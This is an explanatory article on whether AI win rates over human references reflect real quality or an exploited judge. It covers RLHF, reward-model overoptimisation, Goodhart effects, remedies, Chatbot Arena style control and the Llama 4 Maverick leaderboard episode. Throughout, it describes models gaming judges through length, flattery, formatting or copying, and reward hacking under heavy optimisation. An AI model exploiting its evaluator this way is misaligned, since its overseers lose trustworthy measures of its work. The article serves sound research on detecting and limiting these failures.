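# Scoring above humans on judged evaluations: better work or an exploited judge?

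## What a win rate against a human reference measures

Researchers often evaluate an AI system by asking a judge to choose between its output and a person's work on the same task, such as a summary of the same article or an answer to the same question. The person's version is the human reference. The judge may be a human, often a paid contractor, or a large language model instructed to compare texts (an LLM judge). The system's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its output, with a tie counting as half. At 50%, the judge favours neither side overall.

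Language models now often score above 50%. This may mean that the model did better work than the person. It may also mean that the model has learned what the judge rewards, which can include length, flattery, a persuasive tone or a stereotype of how people write. The difference also matters for training, because developers train models on the same kind of judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method of that name (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human choices between outputs and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. That score is a proxy for the true quality that developers care about, and optimising for it too strongly can leave true quality flat or falling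 (overoptimisation).

### Early wins over human writers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported an early win of this kind. The OpenAI team used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, and kept 123,169 posts with summaries of similar length. Contractors read a post and two summaries and chose the one that would better convey the post to someone who read nothing else. A model trained only to reproduce the writers' summaries won 43% of comparisons against them, while a model a tenth of that size, which the team had trained with RLHF, won 61%.

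A larger RLHF model did better still, but it also wrote longer summaries than people did. The team estimated that at equal length its win rate would be about five points lower, at roughly 65%. Contractors who rated summaries one at a time gave the top mark for overall quality to 45% of this model's summaries and 23% of the human-written ones.

A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to open-ended questions in *WebGPT* (2021). They trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser and write answers with references. People using an equivalent browser supplied about 6,000 demonstrations, and contractors made about 21,500 comparisons between model answers. The best system drafted 64 answers to each question and submitted the one a reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators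 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answer on Reddit 69% of the time. The same system did worse than people on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where 75% of its answers were true.

The gap between 56% and 69% shows that a win rate describes a whole set-up. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) define it in terms of the distribution of prompts, the two sources of output, and the probability that the judge picks one output over the other. Evaluators choose the prompts and the two sources but have to take the judge's probabilities as given.

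The two WebGPT figures are not on the same scale, because Nakano and colleagues hired new judges for the Reddit comparison, gave them shorter instructions and removed the references from the model's answers. Combining the figures to compare the demonstrators with the Reddit writers is therefore unreliable. The result would be a win rate of about 64% for the demonstrators under the Bradley–Terry model, a common assumption that gives each competitor a single strength and sets the odds of winning by the ratio of strengths.

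### Imitation tasks and quality tasks

Whether a 56% win rate counts as success depends on what the model was meant to do. In a quality task, the judge decides which output does the job better, and the human reference is a convenient point of comparison. The win rate can go well above 50%, since a model could write the better summary in 80% of cases.

In an imitation task, the aim is to produce what a person would have produced, so the human output is correct by definition. A perfect imitator would score 50%. No output can be more correct than the human one, so 50% is also the best score that imitation alone can earn, and a score of 57% is as far from perfect imitation as a score of 43%.

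In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write what a particular person would have written next, then ask judges to pick out the real user's reply from a pair. Human judges chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time in chat conversations and 50% of the time in Reddit threads, each with a margin of about five points. The Reddit figure is nominally ideal for a simulator meant to match the real user, but the judges also found the Reddit threads harder, and guessing pulls a score towards 50%. The team capped the training reward because a reply that looks more human than the real user's may reflect a habit of the judge.

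Nakano and colleagues argued that human feedback was essential to their 56% win rate, because a model trained purely to imitate demonstrators should not be expected to beat them. They allowed one exception, which is that an imitator can come out ahead by writing at the demonstrators' usual standard without their occasional lapses. This is a real improvement in question answering but a defect in user simulation, where the simulator ought to lapse as often as real users do.

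### What a score above 50% proves

A win rate supports one firm mathematical conclusion if the comparison meets certain conditions. One is that the judge's choice must depend on the two outputs and not on knowledge of who made them, which is why evaluators hide the source (blinding). Hiding the label may not be enough. Nakano and colleagues considered their Reddit comparison imperfectly blinded even after they removed the references, because the model and the Reddit writers had different styles.

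The order in which the outputs appear also affects the win rate. If a judge picks the first of two equally good outputs 60% of the time, a model that only matches the human reference would get a 60% win rate by always appearing first. Evaluators therefore randomise the order, which cancels the preference for position. With random order and ties split evenly, the judge's probabilities of choosing each output in a pair add up to 1.

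Let P be the distribution of human outputs to a given prompt and Q the distribution of the model's outputs. If evaluators compare two independently drawn human outputs to the same prompt, both come from P, so neither has an advantage. Their probabilities of being chosen add up to 1, so each wins half the time on average. This baseline of 1/2 holds for every judge, however biased or careless.

Let g(y) be the probability that an output y beats a random human output. The average of g over human outputs is 1/2, as the baseline requires. The average of g over the model's outputs is the model's win rate, W. Subtracting one average from the other gives

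W − 1/2 = Σ [Q(y) − P(y)] × g(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Since g(y) always lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when g equals 1 for every output that the model produces more often than people do, and 0 for every other output. In that extreme case the sum equals the total variation distance between P and Q: the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The same reasoning applies to scores below 1/2, so

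|W − 1/2| ≤ TV(P, Q).

Over many prompts, the bound applies to the average of the distances.

A language model reached a win rate of 73% in a 2025 Turing test. That is 0.23 above one half, so the distance between the model's outputs and the human ones is at least 0.23. This means there must be some describable kind of output that the model produces at least 23 percentage points more often than people do.

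We can say slightly more about a judge who scores each output and picks the higher score. This judge's win rate equals AUROC, a measure used in research on detecting machine-written text. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group ranks above a random member of the other (*WaveDetect*, 2026). *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses the bound AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions. Under this bound, a 73% win rate implies a distance of at least about 0.27.

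These bounds apply to the true win rate, which a finite test only estimates. Wang and colleagues measured 57% in chat from 600 judgements, with an interval of 52% to 62%. The low end of that interval implies a distance of at least 0.02.

The derivation does not restrict what g rewards, so the excess shows only that the model's outputs differ from the human ones in a way that this judge responds to, not that they are better. Suppose that people write a long answer 20% of the time and a model does so 70% of the time, and that the judge always prefers long answers to short ones and otherwise picks at random. The model's win rate is 75%. It would also be 75% if "long" and "short" were replaced with "accurate" and "inaccurate" and the numbers stayed the same.

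A score of 50% doesn't show that model and human outputs have the same distribution either. A judge who picks at random will give any model 50% on average. A model can also reach 50% by being better than people on half the prompts and worse on the other half.

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) gives a less obvious case. Suppose people draw their sentences evenly from a large set, and a model always repeats one sentence from that set. A judge who sees one sentence at a time can do no better than chance at telling the model from people, just as with a perfect model. Hashimoto and colleagues found a milder form of this when they made a headline-writing model favor its most likely words more strongly. They scored its headlines on a scale from 0 (fully distinguishable from human headlines) to 1 (indistinguishable). The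 model scored 0.92 on human ratings alone, but only 0.26 when they also took into account the probability it assigned to each headline, because it covered so little of the human range.

That defect is harmless where any good output will do, but serious in open-ended dialogue or in simulating a population of users. Showing the judge more than one output from each source helps to expose it. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if two sources differ at all, the distance between batches of independent texts from them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. When the distance between the sources is 0.1, even the best possible detector reaches an AUROC of only about 0.6 from a single text, but it can become almost certain with enough texts from the same source.

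### Sources of the excess

Judge exploitation means scoring higher through features that the judge rewards but that do not make the output better at its task. It does not require intent, because training that favours high scores will favour such features whether or not the model represents the judge in any way. Honest superiority means winning the comparison through features that do make the output better. A single score can reflect both. For example, a longer summary may score higher both because it covers more of what matters and because it looks more thorough.

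Changing the judges can help distinguish better work from an exploited judge. If better-informed or more careful judges still prefer the model's output, the case that it is better than the human reference grows stronger. If the preference disappears, the earlier judges were probably rewarding something other than quality.

Judge noise, meaning random error in the judges' choices, works differently from both. If a model is truly better in 70% of pairs and judges choose wrongly, at random, in 20% of them, the model scores 62%. Random error pulls every score towards 50%, so it cannot make a model that is worse overall score as the winner, except by luck in a small sample. In a test of 100 comparisons, a model exactly level with the human reference will score 55% or more nearly one time in five.

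Real judges are noisy enough to keep a better model's win rate noticeably below 100%. In the main evaluations by Stiennon and colleagues, contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If all comparisons were equally hard and every disagreement came from an error, each contractor would be wrong about 16% of the time, and a model that was better in every pair would win only 84% of them. Some of the disagreement surely reflects taste, so this is a rough estimate.

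Noise can also look like bias when evaluators examine only the comparisons that a model should have lost. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) re-examined reports that LLM judges favour their own writing. One small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose its own answer 49.8% of the time when that answer was the worse one, about the rate expected from random choice. When the researchers replaced the model's answer with an equally poor one from another model, its choices barely changed. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance under this control, though clear self-preference remained for some larger models.

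A model may also win because the human reference is weak. Its output is then truly better than the reference, and careful judges will confirm this, but the person who wrote the reference was rushed, underpaid, inexpert or doing a somewhat different job. Partly for this reason, Nakano and colleagues put more weight on their 56% win rate against their own demonstrators than on their 69% against Reddit answers. Many questions on the Reddit forum attract only a few low-effort answers, and people go there for simplified, original explanations. The demonstrators were mostly graduates, earned an hourly wage and spent about 15 minutes on each answer, so a win over them gives little indication of how the system would fare against a specialist with an afternoon.

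It can take a second experiment to tell whether a high win rate comes from a weak reference or an exploited judge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a forerunner of the Reddit summary work, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model that beat human summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time and human summaries of news articles 84% of the time. Each win was a majority vote of three judges, which magnifies a consistent preference. If three independent judges each favour the model 88% of the time, a majority will favour it 96% of the time. Even so, the margins were very large, and the researchers found them worrying.

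The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source. A crude rule that copied the first three sentences beat the human summaries even more often, winning 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news. Ziegler and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and their instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. Copying is also quick to check, so judges in a hurry may have used it as a shortcut for judging summaries, and the model may have learned to copy because this earned it better ratings.

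Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, then trained their contractors much more closely, with detailed instructions, regular feedback and checks on agreement. These contractors rated simple copying of Reddit posts poorly. This suggests that the earlier result involved judge exploitation, although the team had also filtered out very short human summaries, which made the reference stronger.

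On news articles, the copied opening still scored higher than the human summaries, with an average quality rating of 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54. Adjusting for length cut its rating to 5.68, still slightly ahead. The researchers read 20 cases where contractors strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The human summaries were highlights from the news sites, often meant for readers who had already seen the headline. Here the contractors' choices were reasonable, and the copied opening won in large part because the reference summaries were weak.

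## How optimising for a judge's score pulls it away from quality

A judge's random errors do limited harm in a plain comparison, where they only pull the win rate towards 50%, but they do more harm when someone uses the judge's scores to choose which outputs to keep. Suppose a judge gives each output a score equal to its true quality plus a random error that averages zero. The scores are right on average across all outputs, but too high on average among the top scorers, because most of those got there through a mix of real quality and lucky error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value and so overpays.

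If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the size of the effect has a simple formula. For an output that scores s above average,

expected quality above average = s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)],

where Var stands for variance. With equal variances, an output that scores 2 above average has an expected quality only 1 above average. If the error has four times the variance of quality, the figure is 0.4.

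Selection still improves quality under these assumptions. The simplest way to select is best-of-n sampling, in which a model drafts n outputs and submits the one with the highest score. The best WebGPT system worked this way, with n = 64. If quality and error both have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 10 drafts has an expected score about 2.2 above average and an expected quality about 1.1 above average. For 1,000 drafts, these figures rise to 4.6 and 2.3. Half of every expected gain in score comes from error, but expected quality never falls, so overoptimisation requires a different kind of error.

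### Rare, large errors

A judge might score perfectly, except that one output in 1,000 contains a glitch that adds 10 points. Quality again has a variance of 1. With 100 drafts, a glitch rarely turns up, and the winner's expected quality is about 2.3 above average. With 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains a glitch. A glitched draft then wins whatever its quality, so the winner's expected quality drops to about 1.4 above average.

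The damage is temporary in this example because every glitch adds the same amount to the score. Among 100,000 drafts, about 100 would be glitched, and the judge would rank those correctly by quality, bringing the winner's quality back to about 2.5. Quality can't recover if there is always a bigger glitch to find. This is roughly what happens when an error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A normal distribution has a light tail.

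*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens to quality as the score needed for selection rises without limit. If the judge's error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of the selected outputs returns to the average of all outputs. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected quality instead grows without limit, provided that quality itself has no ceiling. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

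### The founding experiment

Tracing such a curve with human judges would take a great many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and defined its "gold" score as true quality. The OpenAI team used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

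They optimised in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning, the final step of RLHF. To measure how far each method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability of output y before optimisation and π(y) is its probability afterwards,

KL = Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

The divergence is 0 if the model hasn't changed, and it grows as the model shifts towards outputs it used to produce rarely. For best-of-n it depends only on the number of drafts, n: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

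Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted the gain in gold score, R, with two formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how much later losses reduce that improvement. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Optimising a larger language model hardly changed where the gold score peaked.

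To see the shape of the curve, take the made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.3 for best-of-n:

| Drafts (n) | KL | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), which is about 43 drafts here. The proxy score keeps rising, because adding drafts to a batch can never lower the highest score in it. The first 10 drafts deliver over 90% of the best possible gain in quality.

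### Why quality falls

Gao and colleagues noted that independent Gaussian error in the proxy's scores cannot explain a fall in quality. They attributed the fall mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

Heavy tails are another possible cause, and Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot outputs looked roughly normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only sequences that the chatbot would almost never write. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search was far from exhaustive, but its results count against heavy tails as the usual cause.

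Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that the size of the error depends on quality. In one of their examples, a judge scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet the highest scores go to middling outputs with large errors in their favour. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a worse case, in which large errors tend to accompany low quality and the worst output gets the highest score.

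A judge can be accurate on almost all outputs and still be a poor target for optimisation. Khalaf and colleagues simulated a proxy that matched true quality except among its top-scoring 5% of outputs, which it ranked in reverse order of quality. The highest-scoring draft in a batch of 50 comes from that 5% in 92% of batches. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues more generally that a proxy's accuracy among the best outputs is what matters, and that its average accuracy over all outputs is a poor guide.

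### The peak and the human reference

These formulas don't include human work, so the peak can be above or below the human reference. In the example above, suppose that a specialist's answers are on average 1.5 better than the model's unselected drafts. The model's largest gain is 0.83, so it never catches up. If its developers go from 43 drafts to 1,000, the model exploits the judge more and its true quality falls further below the specialist's.

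Suppose that the human reference came from a hurried contractor whose answers are only 0.3 better than the unselected drafts. With two drafts to choose from, the model overtakes the contractor, at 0.38, and its quality keeps rising up to 43 drafts. At 1,000 drafts it is past its peak but still ahead of the contractor, at 0.66. Beating the human reference therefore doesn't show whether a model has passed its peak. Finding out requires measuring quality at several levels of optimisation.

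*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) included a human reference, which Gao and colleagues' curves lacked. It examined methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. It plotted the trained models' win rates over human answers, as judged by GPT-4, against KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

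In both experiments, a model stood in for true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between the labels people give and what they actually want, which can arise when labellers choose outputs that only appear to do the job. Evaluations with human judges also have this gap.

The problem also occurs outside training. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same job and are open to the same spurious correlations. A developer who tries 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest win rate is doing best-of-50 selection on the judge's score.

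### Newer tests of the curve

Answer keys give a firmer standard of quality than a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied best-of-n to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, using a small Llama model and an open reward model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 drafts. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A faulty gold model cannot explain these falls, because a wrong answer counts as wrong however well it reads.

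The same pattern appears when developers replace the general reward model with a checklist of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained this way on medical questions. Its gold score on a separate set of health questions peaked at 31.2% at about step 240, then declined while its proxy score climbed to 72%. In the equivalent science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that selecting from larger batches increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores.

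The decline is common but not universal. Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as optimisation increases: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained four language models with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Three eventually lost quality, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with no clear decline.

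How far a developer can safely go depends partly on how much preference data the proxy has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 drafts. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

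√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Extra optimisation stops helping once K exceeds roughly log M, and extra data brings slow returns. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

The experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, but log M explained 99.0%. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences, or with a model whose parameters change during training.

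A judge that scores better on a fixed test can still be worse to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared language-model judges of creative writing. It found that judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed comparisons, but models trained against judges that answered directly usually reached a higher peak quality.

### Remedies

To keep the model near its starting point, developers commonly subtract from its reward a penalty that grows with its KL divergence from that point. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and that true quality at any given divergence was no better with the penalty than without it. They warned that the result might depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if errors in the reward have heavy tails. A model could then behave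 normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output with a huge undeserved score, which would make its average reward arbitrarily high while barely increasing the divergence.

Early stopping ends training near the peak in quality, so it requires a way to detect that peak. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes running a separate evaluation during training, stopping after several declines in a row, and returning to the best earlier version. In simulations, this rule wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when an automatic detector found reward exploitation gave higher win rates than a KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge. If the separate evaluation shares the reward model's errors, however, its scores will keep rising past the true peak.

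Reward shaping changes the reward so that very high scores bring little extra benefit. Fu and colleagues take the reward model's score for an output, subtract the score for the starting model's output, and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. Increasing the difference from 0 to 2 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, while increasing it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the shaped reward is the estimated probability that a judge would prefer the new output to the starting model's.

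In their main test, a model trained on the unshaped reward for one pass through the data had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against its own starting point. With shaping, the win rate was 70.8%. Comparing the models at the end of training exaggerates the benefit, however. Fu and colleagues report that shaping did little to improve the best version reached during training, and that its main advantage is a longer period in which training can be stopped and still produce a good model. Some of the damage without shaping also came from instability. In one larger model, the proxy score eventually collapsed along with the win rate, which would not have happened if the model had only been exploiting its judge.

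Limiting the reward has a drawback if quality really does differ by very large amounts. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, where a limited reward would remove the incentive to account for huge gains and losses.

Other remedies rely less on the judge's score when selecting a draft. Khalaf and colleagues favour picking a draft at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be picked, over always taking the top one. In their simulation with the flawed top 5%, this raised true quality by about 10% once there were around 50 drafts or more, though tuning the method requires some true scores. Yu and colleagues train a small network on the model's typical answers and subtract points from drafts it identifies as unusual. This kept accuracy on the mathematics problems at 81.1% with 512 drafts. On the harder reasoning tasks, choosing the most typical draft without using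 the reward model scored 22.1%, against 11.0% for combining typicality with the reward model's score.

Developers can also collect new labels on the optimised model's outputs and retrain the reward model. If the coefficients stay constant from round to round, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final quality. Two rounds would add 0.69βd, three 1.10βd and four 1.39βd, so each round helps less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations, with improvements levelling off after about three rounds.

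An ensemble averages the scores of several judges so that their individual errors partly cancel. This helps less the more the judges make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, an output that one judge scored 2 above average had an expected quality of 1. If the same score were the average of five judges with fully independent errors, the expected quality would be 1.67. If half of each judge's error variance is common to all of them, five judges raise it only to 1.25, and no number of judges can raise it above 1.33. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that comparing the judges' scores also can't reveal an error they all share, because it causes no disagreement between them.

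## Length, formatting and selective submission in chatbot arenas

Developers have more reason to optimise for a judge's score when that score decides their place in a public ranking. The best-known ranking of AI models by human votes is Chatbot Arena. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026, according to Arena.

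Chatbot arenas compare models only with other models, so a high rank doesn't show how a model's answers would compare with a person's. Models can still exploit the judges, because the judges are people. A model can beat other models by writing longer, tidier or friendlier answers, as well as by writing more useful ones.

### From votes to ratings

Raw win rates would make a poor ranking, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look too strong. The arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead. If a and b are the logarithms of two models' strengths,

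P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + e^−(a − b)].

The difference a − b is then the log-odds of a win for A. A win rate of 64%, for example, means odds of 0.64/0.36, or 1.78 to 1, and a log-odds of 0.575. The arena uses logistic regression to find the strengths that best predict all the votes. It reports them on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a log-odds of 0.575 is a lead of 100 points.

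This lets the arena compare models that have never been matched directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is predicted to beat C 76% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions such ratings need: the comparisons must be an unbiased sample, strengths must be transitive, and a chain of matches must connect every model to every other.

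Arena does not count votes cast after the models' names appear, according to its *FAQ*. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists filters for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, prompts that many users repeat, and users whose votes look arbitrary. These filters protect the blinding and reduce noise, but they do not correct for preferences that most voters share, such as a liking for long answers.

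### Style control

In the 2024 arena rankings, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above many larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation among users suggested. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that ran the arena at the time, tested whether length and formatting were responsible. It measured each answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and counted its headers, bold phrases and lists.

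For each vote, the group computed the difference between the two answers on each feature as a share of their total. For length, this is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

A gap of 20 tokens counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the ratio of the gap to the combined length is 0.02, and for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it is 0.33. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with a language model as judge, instead divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and passes the result through a function that stays between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of extreme gaps.

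LMSYS then rescaled the differences and added them to the regression. With a single style feature, the equation becomes

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + c × z,

where z is the rescaled style difference and c measures how strongly voters respond to it. The regression estimates a, b and c together. It can separate them because the same model writes longer answers on some occasions than on others. If models tend to do better against the same opponents when their answers are relatively long, c comes out positive. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which now estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

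Suppose that model A beats model B 64% of the time, a log-odds of 0.575. A's answers are always longer, with a length difference of z = 1.6, and the length coefficient estimated from votes across the whole arena is c = 0.25. Length then accounts for 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.175 is a win rate of about 54%, so adjusting for length cuts A's rating lead from 100 points to 30.

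In the real data, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, a one-unit increase in z for length would raise the win rate in an even match from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a preference for length explained much of the apparent preference for lists.

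Adjusting for length and formatting moved some models a long way. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Adjusting for formatting alone lifted Claude 3 Opus eight places, and adjusting for length alone lifted it two. A version of ChatGPT stayed first under every adjustment, so style accounted for only part of the ranking.

### Limits of the adjustment

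Style control assumes that style and substance are separate, but longer answers can contain more substance. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that shows its working is both longer and more likely to be right. Voters who care only about correctness would then choose longer answers more often, producing a positive length coefficient in the regression, and the adjustment would take points away from a model for showing its working. LMSYS had not randomized answer length, so its data cannot establish whether voters prefer length itself or what longer answers contain.

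The same method is easier to defend when the feature plainly has nothing to do with quality. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison inserted into ordinary one-model chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression. Correcting for position loses nothing that users want, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better, but correcting for a clear layout may.

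Voters' response to style also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena left style control out of its default ranking of models that search the web, because style affected votes differently on search tasks.

Arena does not consider rewarding style a mistake and is more concerned about attractive writing that hides errors. In July 2026 it introduced an optional ranking that measures those errors directly. Its software extracts checkable claims from a sample of answers, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a separate contest on facts, by a margin that depends on the size of the gap. By default, the combined ranking gives these contests 25% of the weight and human votes the rest.

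Arena checked more than 2 million claims this way and found only a weak positive correlation between a model's score from voters and its score for facts. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's and xAI's models held steady or gained, Anthropic's and Google's held steady or lost, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply.

A weak correlation can arise even if voters don't reward errors, because a model that declines to answer makes no false claims, yet voters are right to mark it down for being unhelpful. Arena also notes that a long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote while containing more mistakes. That would be judge exploitation, and style control would correct for it only to the extent that the advantage came from length or layout.

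### Llama 4 Maverick

Any feature left out of the regression can still affect the adjusted score. This mattered in April 2025, when Meta released two Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, ranked second in the arena with a score of 1417, which Meta highlighted in its press release, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Testers then noticed that the version in the arena was not the one Meta had released to the public. The arena version was labelled "optimized for conversationality", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

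LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what LMArena expected, and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described the customised version's answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. That version ranked fifth with style control. LMArena also tested the version that the public could download, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

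Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

Style control moved the customised version down only three places, a small part of the gap to 32nd. Style that the four features did not capture may explain part of the remaining gap. Arena later added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression, using a Google model to grade tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The customised Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 then dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

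Tone has the same ambiguity as length. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, winning 54% of the time. Arena suspects this is because some users asked the chatbot to insult them, in which case the harsh answer did what they asked. A cheerful answer may likewise suit a user who wants encouragement.

Ranks also exaggerate the difference between the two versions. Many models had nearly equal scores, so a model could fall dozens of places by losing a moderate number of points. The two versions may have differed in substance too, and some users may have had good reasons to prefer talking to the customised one. The score still misled people who used it to judge the model they could download, because a different model had earned it.

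### Selective submission

Singh and colleagues analysed data on 2 million arena votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants in the arena shortly before the Llama 4 launch, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google had tested 10 over the same months. A provider could test several variants under code names, choose the best and leave the other scores unpublished. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had entered its own models.

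This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, so the winning score is probably due in part to luck in which votes the variant received. To show the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

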